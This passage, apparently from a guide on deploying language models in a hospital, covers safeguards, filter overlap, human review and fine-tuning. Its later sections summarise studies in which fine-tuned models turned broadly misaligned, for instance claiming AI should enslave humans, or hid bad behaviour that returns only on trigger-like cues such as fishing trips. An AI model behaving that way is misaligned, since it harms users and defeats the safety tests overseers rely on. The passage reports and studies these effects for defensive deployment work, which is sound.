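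The researchers first simulated 5,000 cycles with eight situations whose failure rates they had set, and the estimates converged on those rates. They then applied the method to an object detector and a public collection of driving images. The detector found 65% of the people in the images, both overall and on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, for which the CUBICS estimate is 25%.

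CUBICS gave the same overall estimate, to four decimal places, as simply pooling all the images, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The method is useful because it breaks the results down by situation. Herd and colleagues conclude that the foggy result would justify restricting use in fog or collecting more data. Oddly, they group it with situations in which the detector seems adequate but the evidence is thin, even though a rate of 25% isn't adequate. Even with only 22 people, the true rate is probably below 50%, unless many of the 22 appear in the same few images and so don't count as independent trials.

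Estimates for situations with few results are also sensitive to labelling errors. When the researchers deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy record, the foggy estimate rose. From their figures, mislabelling 1% of the 4,242 people seen on clear days as foggy cases would add about 42 results and raise the foggy estimate from 25% to about 50%. Such errors had less effect in the larger record for snowy nights.

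The method has other acknowledged limits. It assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation, gives old evidence as much weight as new, and can't account for conditions nobody thought to list. The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions give 1,024 situations, most with hardly any data. The method has been tested only in simulation and on stored images, not in live use.

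A recipient of a language model could use the basic idea without the full mathematics. It could keep a table with one row for each language and type of sender, recording how many answers its reviewers have checked and how many were wrong. Rows with few checked answers would show where the recipient is relying on the model with little evidence.

### When the provider changes or withdraws a version

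Once a model is updated, the recipient's earlier test and monitoring results are evidence about a different model. The recipient should start a new CUBICS record for the new version, because thousands of old successes would hide its failures if the old record continued. AMLAS likewise applies its deployment stage to every later update.

Updating the sepsis model could cause problems even though the new version is better. Studies of the first version used alert thresholds of 5, 6 and 8, while the second version caught 60% of cases at thresholds between 14 and 37. A hospital that updated the model but kept its threshold of 6 would probably have given its staff far too many alerts. The four health systems in the 2026 study kept the first version running in the background after the switch, so Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients.

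The recipient doesn't have to start from nothing. Facts about its own setting, such as the languages its users write in and the hours its staff work, don't change with the model. The work it does have to repeat falls into a rough order:

- Compare the new version's documents with the old ones, and reopen every assumption whose evidence came from the old version.
- Run the new version on a saved set of test cases, and look at each case where the two versions disagree.
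- Set thresholds again, and check that the surrounding software can still read the output.
- Run both versions side by side on real cases before switching, if the old one is still available.
- Review the error log, since old errors may have gone and new ones appeared.

The disagreements between the old and new versions are worth reading one by one because an average score can hide serious new mistakes. If the new version corrects 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases and introduces 10, its score rises by two percentage points, but the 10 new mistakes might all be missed emergencies. The recipient should also add new cases to the saved set from time to time, because a team that keeps adjusting its prompts to the same cases will gradually overestimate how well the product works.

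Some changes to a model are unannounced. A recipient can catch many of these by measuring how much the answers to a few dozen fixed requests normally vary from day to day, then sending the same requests every day and looking for a larger shift.

When a model is withdrawn, the recipient has to test a replacement before the notice period ends. A recipient that needs 300 urgent cases and sees eight a day will take more than five weeks to collect them, which could use up most of a sixty-day notice period. If it has saved such cases since launch, with the correct answers, it can test a replacement in an afternoon and spend the remaining weeks running it in the background. It should also know how it would work without a model, in case no replacement passes in time.

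## Narrowing the use or adding safeguards when an assumption fails

The Portuguese hospital wants a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, but three of the provider's assumptions are false there. Patients shorten words, one message in five is about somebody else, and nobody reads messages at weekends. A car maker that found such a mismatch with a supplier's part could accept it, change the vehicle, or have the supplier change the part. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to change it for one hospital, so most of the hospital's options involve its own software and staff.

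### The recipient's choices

The hospital can decline a use altogether, as it should with medical advice that no nurse has read. It can also narrow the use until the assumption holds. For example, its web form could ask who the message is about, and the software could pass on only messages from adults about themselves. The other 80 or so messages a day would go to the nurses in order of arrival, as they do now. This works only if people answer the question correctly.

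The provider assumed that no message would wait more than 24 hours. The hospital could also meet that assumption by having a nurse read all the waiting messages at 9:00 every Saturday and Sunday. But a patient having a heart attack can't wait 24 hours, so meeting the assumption doesn't by itself make the hospital's use safe.

A safeguard limits the consequences of a false assumption without making it true. If the model sometimes fails to detect the "n" in "n consigo respirar" ("I can't breathe"), a simple rule could alert the on-call doctor to every message that contains "respirar", whatever level the model assigns it.

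The hospital could also choose a model whose provider tested it in conditions closer to its own, although it would then have a new list of assumptions to compare. The differences between models can be large. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5.3 to 62.7% for a medical version of Llama 3. The newer GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1%, so a recipient can't simply pick the latest model, or one with "medical" in its name. Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Grok-4.3 gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of the questions overall but 75.5% in one of the ten categories. (A GPT-5 model judged the answers, and it may share blind spots with the other OpenAI models.)

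Finally, the recipient can train the model further on its own data, which may also change behaviour that it wanted to keep.

### What decides between them

The choice depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone would notice the error in time, and what each option costs. If the model assigns too low an urgency level to an appointment request, the patient waits a little longer, which the hospital can probably accept. For a more serious message, the hospital has to compare how soon someone would notice the error with how soon the patient would come to harm. For example, a daily check at weekends would catch a misjudged rash in time but could catch a misjudged heart attack too late.

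The check also takes a lot of nurse time. If 400 messages arrive each weekend day and a nurse needs 30 seconds for each, reading them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, or about 350 hours a year. Adding a line to the form that tells people with chest pain to ring 112, the emergency number, takes almost no staff time and works immediately for anyone who follows it. The hospital might reasonably do both, since some patients won't follow the advice.

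The cost of a safeguard should matter less as the potential harm gets worse. When an error could kill someone and nobody would notice it in time, the recipient needs a safeguard that works even if nobody notices the error. If it can't find one, it should decline that use, even if a cheaper safeguard is available.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers use a hierarchy of controls to decide which measures to try first. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, gives a seven-step version that starts with removing the hazard and ends with emergency response. The second column of the table applies these steps to the hospital.

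| Kind of measure | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Eliminate or reduce the hazard | The form sends people with chest pain or trouble breathing to 112 instead of accepting a message |
| Build safety into the design | Yes-or-no questions about serious symptoms replace free text that the model might misread |
| Engineered barriers that prevent harm | The model's account can't send messages or change records |
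| Automatic protection | The software puts any message without a level at the top of the queue |
| Barriers that reduce harm | An automatic reply tells patients when a nurse will read the message and what to do if they get worse |
| Procedures and organisation | Nurses check a sample of messages that the model considered harmless |
| Personal protection and emergency response | A doctor calls back any patient whose message the model misjudged |

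Measures near the top of the table are usually more dependable because they work without anyone having to recognise an error. A content filter is automatic protection and human review is a procedure, so both belong further down, although people often suggest them first for a language model. The order isn't a strict ranking of effectiveness. For example, the form removes the hazard only for patients who recognise their symptoms, and a patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion will still send a message.

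Engineers also combine measures as layers of protection, so that one can stop what another misses. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* warns that complementary layers aren't necessarily equally effective or statistically independent.

People in the AI industry call many of these measures "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of AI guardrails, suggests that the concept may be too simple and that safety engineering could offer more specific ways to control risk. The table gives some support for this, because a recipient that reports having "guardrails" might have removed a hazard or only told its staff to be careful.

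Comparing a filter to a roadside barrier can also mislead. dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026), an account of a staff debate, reports the objection that a physical guardrail is tangible and fairly predictable, and that people can usually see the damage when it fails. A filter that misses a harmful message leaves no visible damage. A filter also classifies text, so it may work well in one language and badly in another. The recipient therefore has to check the filter's assumptions of use as well as the model's.

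### Two filters that miss the same cases

A filter on the model's inputs can make up for a failed assumption about users or their messages, for example by diverting messages in an untested language. A filter on its outputs can partly replace the provider's own filters when a recipient runs downloaded weights. Using either filter adds the assumption that it recognises harmful text in the new setting.

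Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful cases and the recipient adds a second one that also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful cases and fail independently, 1% of harmful cases get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if the second filter misses half of what the first missed, 5% get through (0.1 × 0.5). A recipient that assumed independence would then let through five times as many harmful cases as it expected. With a third filter that misses half of what is left, 2.5% would get through, compared with 0.1% if all three filters missed 10% independently.

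The overlap affects false alarms too. If two filters each flag 5% of harmless messages and either can block a message, together they will block 9.75% of harmless messages when their false alarms are independent. If they share half their false alarms, they will block only 7.5%. A second filter that is similar to the first therefore adds less protection, but it also blocks fewer additional harmless messages.

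Filters are likely to fail together when their developers built them on the same base model, trained them on the same examples or used the same definition of harm. If the hospital's model overlooked the "n" the first time, it may well do so again when the hospital asks it to check its own answers.

Studies of question-answering models suggest that filters bought from two different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, particularly if they are accurate overall or have characteristics in common. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least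 one of 15 models. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports overlapping errors, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. None of these studies tested filters, so the errors of a given pair of filters could overlap more or less.

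A recipient can measure the overlap by running the second filter on the harmful cases that the first one missed. This takes many test cases, because if the first filter misses 10% of 100 harmful cases, only ten are left for testing the second. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that is easy to adapt to filters that only pass or block. The adapted measure is the number of harmful cases that both filters miss, divided by the number that at least one misses. The two independent filters above would score about 5%, and the overlapping pair 33%.

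Different kinds of filter may overlap less. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared word lists with filters based on language models and found only weak or moderate agreement. The model-based filters also flagged kinds of text the word lists didn't cover, such as privacy violations. However, some of the disagreement comes from false alarms. Word lists can block harmless mentions of body parts, which would be a serious problem for a hospital whose patients write about breast lumps.

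### Filters in unfamiliar settings

Many studies of filters report F1, which combines the share of harmful cases a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect filter scores 100.

A filter's performance can depend heavily on language. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two filters built on the same base model, and the one trained in English averaged 64 across several languages, while the one trained on multilingual data averaged 82. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, found that every family of filters did best in English. A language mismatch can also cause false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses training data designed to stop the filter from treating text as more dangerous merely because it isn't in the Latin alphabet.

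Models aren't always safest in English, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested the models' own refusals, not separate filters, and found that 22 of 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The hospital would have to test a filter in Portuguese to know whether it works better or worse than in English.

A filter can miss harmful specialist text because technical terms may hide the harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares filters on six general test sets and on prompts about finance, medicine and law. The table gives F1 scores for some of the filters.

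| Filter | General tests (average) | Specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 93.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.5 |

WildGuard scored as well on specialist prompts as on general ones, but ShieldGemma scored far lower on the specialist prompts, so a filter's general score was a poor guide to its specialist score. ExpGuard's lead may be partly due to the test, because Choi and colleagues, who built the filter, created its training data and the specialist prompts in much the same way.

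ShieldGemma did far better in the study by Li and colleagues, where a smaller version caught about 95% of the dangerous medical questions. (They report 98.5%, but their count is 1,044 of 1,100.) Many of their questions concern blatant harms such as poisoning, whereas Choi and colleagues looked for risks that only a specialist might notice. A provider that says only that it tested a filter on "medical text" therefore leaves out how obvious the risks were, which could completely change the result.

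Long conversations cause other problems, because warning signs may build up over several messages or get lost among harmless ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 was nearly perfect on computer-generated conversations, but its AUROC fell to 0.695 on conversations written by people. Another filter, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* similarly describes a filter that had an F1 of 99 on synthetic examples but missed about 11% of harmful cases in a smaller set of indirect and coded examples written by people.

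Checking a conversation one sentence at a time misses less harmful content but raises more false alarms. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found that three fairly small models caught fewer harmful sentences as the surrounding text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. When Llama 3 judged sentences separately, it caught 98% of the toxic ones in one data set, but 72% of the sentences it flagged were not toxic. Ghorbanpour and Fraser built the long texts from unrelated sentences, so results might differ for real conversations.

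### False alarms when harmful cases are rare

Even a fairly accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if harmful messages are rare. In *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), psychologists played patients in conversations with a mental-health chatbot, and other psychologists judged only 3.7% of the patients' messages to show a current risk of harm. They classed remarks like "I'm drowning in work" and accounts of past trauma as safe, though general-purpose filters can mistake them for a crisis.

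A second check can reduce the false alarms. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues describe a quick filter followed by a slower step that reconsiders each flagged message. On one public data set, adding the second step cut the share of safe messages wrongly flagged from 10% to 1.6%, while the share of unsafe messages caught fell from 88.8% to 87.7%.

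If these rates applied to 1,000 messages of which 37 were unsafe, the numbers would be:

| | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 33 | 96 | 25% |
| With the second step | 32 | 15 | 68% |

In the data set, 91% of the first filter's alarms were correct because about half of the messages were unsafe. A recipient that expected the same share in its own service would greatly overestimate how reliable its alarms were. Adding the second step results in about one more missed message per 1,000 but 81 fewer false alarms, which is probably worthwhile if staff would otherwise start ignoring the alarms.

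A filter can also have a low false alarm rate because it rarely flags a type of text, whether or not it is harmful. On one of the legal test sets in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 90% of harmless cases, while Azure Content Safety and a small version of ShieldGemma flagged none. Azure and a larger ShieldGemma scored below 20 on the legal prompts in Choi and colleagues' test, so the lack of false alarms on legal text isn't a good sign.

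Whether a blocked request is a false alarm depends on the recipient's purpose. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models that blocked requests for mentioning harmful procedures. The researchers counted these blocks as errors under their definition of harm, but noted that other services might want such requests blocked. A poison-control centre and a school could therefore score the same filter very differently.

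The recipient also has to decide what to do with flagged messages. When Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3 in front of a model that was already fairly safe, the share of unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter mostly just blocked the question. The same filter blocked 7.4% of harmless medical exam questions. At that rate, it would block about 30 harmless messages a day at the hospital, so the hospital should send flagged messages to a nurse instead of blocking them.

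*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a commercial mental-health chatbot that responds to alarms in a similar way. When two successive checks confirm a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The banner doesn't depend on the chatbot, so it appears even if the chatbot misjudges the conversation, but someone still has to be available to answer.

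### Retrieval from approved sources

Retrieval can make up for a failed assumption about the model's knowledge. Software searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant ones to the model along with the user's request. For example, if the model learned American triage advice but the hospital follows Portuguese guidelines, the software can give it the Portuguese guidelines.

Retrieval adds assumptions that the documents are correct and up to date, that the search finds the right one, and that the model follows it. If the search finds the right page 95% of the time and the model follows that page 97% of the time, about 92% of answers will be based on the approved guidance. The other 8% may look just as trustworthy, especially if they cite an approved document that doesn't apply.

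Adding documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can also weaken a filter that worked before. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five model-based filters 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with harmless passages from Wikipedia. The input filters changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average (range 3% to 24%), and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. Output filters changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases. A single document was enough to cause much of the effect.

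The hospital could avoid some of this by having the input filter check each message before the software adds any documents. But the filter would then not check the documents, which is acceptable only if outsiders can't edit them. More generally, a recipient that adds one safeguard should retest the others.

### Limits on tools and permissions

Limits on what a model can do are useful when the recipient can't rely on the model to stay within its task, or when the model may face prompt injection. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering alone usually can't make an agent with broad access to tools safe, and that stopping an action beforehand is often safer than filtering afterwards because some actions can't be undone.

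A filter that stops 95% of attempts to make an agent delete patient records lets one in 20 through. If the agent's account has no permission to delete records, every attempt will fail, regardless of how persuasive the message is, what language it is in, or whether a filter recognises the attack.

Limiting a model's permissions works only if someone set them correctly and nobody has relaxed them since, as staff may do to save time. The evaluation incidents of July 2026 happened because people believed that a connection was closed when it was open, so the recipient should test the limits by attempting the forbidden action, as the hospital's IT manager did. Limits also don't prevent harm that the model can cause within its permissions. The hospital's model can only read messages and assign levels, but the main hazard is that it assigns a wrong one.

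### Human review

A human reviewer can compensate for more kinds of failed assumption than any filter can. A competent nurse, for example, can cope with abbreviations, a worried parent or an unusual illness. But the recipient then has to assume that the reviewer has the knowledge, time and authority to correct the model, and does so in practice.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that rules requiring "human oversight" could write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight and control into law. It matters to a recipient whether the reviewer can stop an output before it takes effect or only examine it afterwards. A weekly review of sorted messages may help the hospital improve its system, but it happens too late to help a patient whose message was put at the bottom of the queue earlier that week.

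Reviewers may also rely too much on the model. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) notes that AI systems can bias people's decisions and make them less aware of the situation. If nurses tend to accept the model's level and correct only half of its errors instead of nine in ten, five times as many urgent messages will keep a level that is too low.

Rare errors make it harder for nurses to stay alert. The hospital gets about eight urgent messages a day, so if the model rates one in 100 of them too low, such an error occurs about every 12 days. A nurse would have to read about 5,000 messages to find one, and a better model would make these errors even rarer.

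The hospital can test its nurses with planted errors, like the omissions planted in discharge summaries to test doctors. The errors should resemble the model's real mistakes, because obvious ones would make the nurses look more careful than they are. If the nurses miss too many, the software could hide the model's level on some messages until the nurse has chosen her own. This takes more of her time, but it keeps the model's answer from influencing hers.

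## Training the model further when an assumption fails

The Portuguese hospital could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data. It would collect past messages, have nurses agree on the right urgency level for each, and train the model on these labelled messages. This might deal with two of its three failed assumptions, but the hospital would then depend on a model that its provider had never tested.

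### What training can and cannot repair

Training helps when the model lacks something that examples can teach. The hospital's model could learn that "n" often stands for "não", that a mother may be describing her child's symptoms, and that every reply needs a level from 1 to 6.

Further training can't make up for having no nurse on duty at the weekend. A better model would make fewer mistakes on a Friday evening, but each one could still go unnoticed for 62 hours. Training also can't replace limits on permissions, because it may make a forbidden action rarer but can't rule it out. Some tasks stay unsuitable whatever the training data. For example, training on more patients' messages won't teach a model to tell indigestion from a heart attack if such messages don't contain the information needed.

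The hospital would also need enough examples of urgent messages. Only 2% of its messages are urgent, so a model trained on an ordinary month of them might learn to label every message as not urgent. Urgent messages about somebody else are even rarer, with fewer than 600 a year. If the hospital keeps 300 of those for testing, it has fewer than 300 left for training.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

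Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of numbers, called an adapter, which the software adds to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted table is, apart from a scaling factor,

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and the dimension they share is the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, B and A together have 262,144 weights, or 1.6% as many.

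An adapter takes less computing power to train, and the recipient can store it separately and switch it off to get the original model back. The hospital could therefore use the adapter only for sorting messages and the original model for everything else. A low rank may limit what the model can learn, and *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) suggests this may have happened with its own method. But a small adapter can still change behaviour a lot, and rank 32 was enough to cause some of the large changes described below.

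*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) ranks the ways to customise a model from light to heavy. Rewriting the prompt and adjusting the temperature come first, then retrieval, then fine-tuning (including LoRA), and finally distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A recipient should usually try prompting, temperature changes and retrieval first because they don't change the model's weights. The hospital could start by listing common abbreviations in the system prompt.

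### Evidence from Armenian and Québec French

Further training is most justified for languages that the original training data barely covered. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew models, notes that models often split common words in such languages into many tokens. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, needs about four tokens for an average Armenian word, while a vocabulary built for Armenian needs one and a half.

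Adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary may not help. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) trained two models further on Nepali and English text. Both predicted Nepali best without new tokens. Every version of one model, Llama, also became slightly worse at English, even though half the text was English.

In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) adapted a small Gemma 4 model to Armenian. They had 3.3 billion tokens of Armenian news and 373,000 maths and science problems translated from English. Training on news alone made the model more fluent but cut its score on a reading test by up to 21.2 percentage points. Lowering the learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments at each step, recovered about two-thirds of the drop. Their final mixture was 69% news, 6% maths and science, 20% English web text and 5% code. The resulting model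 scored only 2.2 points higher than the original on average across six Armenian tests.

Further training can also be unnecessary. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on 30 million tokens of Québec French and tested whether they could pick the meaning of a regional expression from ten options. Training on formal text raised the score of the weakest model, CroissantLLM, from 27.5 to 35.7. Stronger models gained little or nothing, and the best scores came from models with no adaptation. For these expressions, choosing a different model worked better than training a weak one. The study didn't compare training with better prompts or retrieval, so it doesn't show whether those would have done as well.

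The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Doubling the mixed training text to 60 million tokens raised CroissantLLM's score by only 0.1 points. Informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered eight of the nine models' scores on Québec expressions but raised all nine models' scores on standard French ones. A team that tested only standard French would have thought the training had worked. Formal text had a drawback too, since CroissantLLM's score on a small set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 56.2 to 37.7.

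Developers often track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it can be a poor guide to how well the model performs its task. When trained without literary texts, CroissantLLM predicted Québec French far better but lost most of its gain on regional expressions. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports the reverse for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. One of its three models, Mistral-7B, got worse at predicting Bashkir but improved the most on a two-way classification task.

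### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken these refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that a few deliberately harmful examples were enough to do this, and that ordinary, harmless data sets also did it to a lesser extent.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer and a small share of the weights, so further training has little to overwrite. Models may also drift back towards what they learned in their much larger original training.

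The table contains recent examples from medical models. In the first three rows, the models answered dangerous medical questions from Li and colleagues. The last two rows come from *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test that uses medical conversations in Japanese, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Original model | Version with medical training | Measure | Original | Medical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
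| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | Unsafe answers | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Further-trained version | Unsafe answers | 20.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | II-Medical-8B | Safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | II-Medical-32B-Preview | Safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The first two medical versions started from the same model, so the difference between them must come from how their developers trained them. The results also depend on the choice of test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall effect of medical training on safety. Several families of medical models got worse, but UltraMedical consistently improved. A recipient that had read only this study might have chosen UltraMedical for its safety.

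The same study suggests that training on medical questions rewards a model for complying, which may erode its refusals. The hospital could cause this problem if it tried to stop the model from returning messages without a level by training it on examples in which every message gets one. That training is right for sorting messages, but the model might then comply too readily in any other product that uses it.

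### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model further on flawed data can also change its behavior on unrelated tasks. In work first released in February 2025 and published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

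The researchers didn't see this effect after training on secure code, or after training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. The models trained on flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a recipient that retested only refusals could miss the problem.

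The rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers had picked their eight main questions partly because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with similar results, but among 12 open models, only two showed the effect in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights.

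Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They trained eight open models on each of 13 flawed data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If r is the share of bad answers before training and r′ the share afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

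If the share of bad answers rises from 20% to 60%, the score is 0.5, because half of the previously acceptable answers have become bad. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two studies may not conflict over size, because the largest model here had 70 billion weights and many of the data sets had nothing to do with code. Some of Ministral's result may reflect a loss of ability, and Qwen's low score may arise because the adapters covered only part of its unusual design.

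The results for the control models are more relevant to most hospitals and firms. Domingues and colleagues trained these models on the same prompts with good answers, and the effect was close to zero. A recipient with clean data therefore has more reason to worry about weakened refusals than about emergent misalignment. But few recipients can be sure their data is clean. A hospital's old records, for example, will contain some wrong decisions.

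A single score can also miss the damage. For two of the 13 data sets, the average rate of bad answers across the eight models was zero on the usual eight questions, but one of these data sets had made the models more deceptive and the other had made them more discriminatory.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the original model already contains a pattern of internal activity resembling a malicious character, and that the training strengthens it. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before training to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost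 at once, but this was largely an effect of response length.

### Remedies that hide the problem

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can mostly avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training earlier. They saved copies of each model during training (checkpoints) and looked for the last one that wasn't significantly worse than a model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. For GPT-4o, whose fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, they used a much lower learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance.

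Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none had an acceptable checkpoint at which it had learned 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a remedy, because the model they followed kept improving at its task after the misalignment had begun. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly gave better alignment for the same success at the task. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of safety, since a small test can miss a small effect. Saving checkpoints is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and gives the recipient an earlier version to return to.

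Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three other remedies. One dilutes the flawed data with good data, another adds a round of good data afterwards, and the third adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three made models look safe on standard questions, but the misalignment came back when the questions resembled the training data. In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no bad answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

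This is a serious problem for recipients because they usually train a model on data from the setting where they will use it. At the hospital, nearly every live message would resemble the training data, but a general safety test would not, so it could miss a problem that patients would encounter every day.

### What to test again

A fine-tuned model is a new component, and the provider's evidence doesn't automatically apply to it. In their safety card, Chae and colleagues recommend at least a spot check of the main safety scenarios after any fine-tuning. A spot check of 20 questions would almost certainly have found an unsafe answer from the medical model with 61.2% unsafe answers. The one with 4.8% would have had a 37% chance of giving 20 safe answers.

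Some of the old evidence survives, but the modifier needs a reason for each item it keeps.

| Evidence | After fine-tuning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the deployment, such as the nurses' hours | Keep | They don't depend on the model |
| Limits on what the model's account can do | Keep | Other software enforces them, whatever the model writes |
| How the provider made the original model | Keep, and add the source of the new data | The new data could also contain errors or tampering |
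| Accuracy on the task | Test again on cases not used in training | The training was meant to change it |
| Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | Test again | Harmless data can weaken them |
| Behaviour in unrelated areas | Test again, with and without features of the training data | Misalignment may appear only when those features are present |
| How many errors the filters and reviewers catch | Test again | The new model may make different errors |
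| Other languages and tasks | Test again, compare with the original, or withdraw the claim | The model may have lost abilities that nobody meant to change |

Comparing the two models can sometimes save work. The new model can be wrong only where the original was also wrong or where the two disagree, so

P(new model wrong) ≤ P(original wrong) + P(the two disagree)

Suppose the provider has shown that the original model is wrong on at most 1% of English messages. If the new model gives the same level as the original on 300 English messages, then by the 3/n rule the two differ on at most about 1% of such messages, so the new model is wrong on at most about 2%. Nobody has to work out the correct levels for this check, but the messages must resemble the provider's test cases. The method suits short answers such as levels much better than free text. It doesn't work for Portuguese abbreviations,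 because there the hospital wants the new model's levels to differ from the original's.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends training and testing several times under different settings, because a single result may not be reliable. A recipient that trains the model once can test the copy it will use, but one that retrains every month also needs to know how much the results vary between runs.

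Hacker and Holweg propose that the provider test the original model in general conditions and the modifier test the new one in its own setting. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original, so that investigators can check whether it produces the same harmful answer. If it doesn't, they consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. This test is useful but can be unfair to the modifier. The same flawed data changed Ministral greatly and Qwen hardly at all, so part of the fault may come from how easily the original model changes.

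### An assumption lost between three organisations

The next recipient can't repeat this reasoning unless the modifier passes on enough information, whether or not EU law counts the modifier as a provider. It should state:

- which version of which model it started from, and whether it changed all the weights or added an adapter;
- where the training data came from, how much there was, in which languages, and whether another model wrote any of it;
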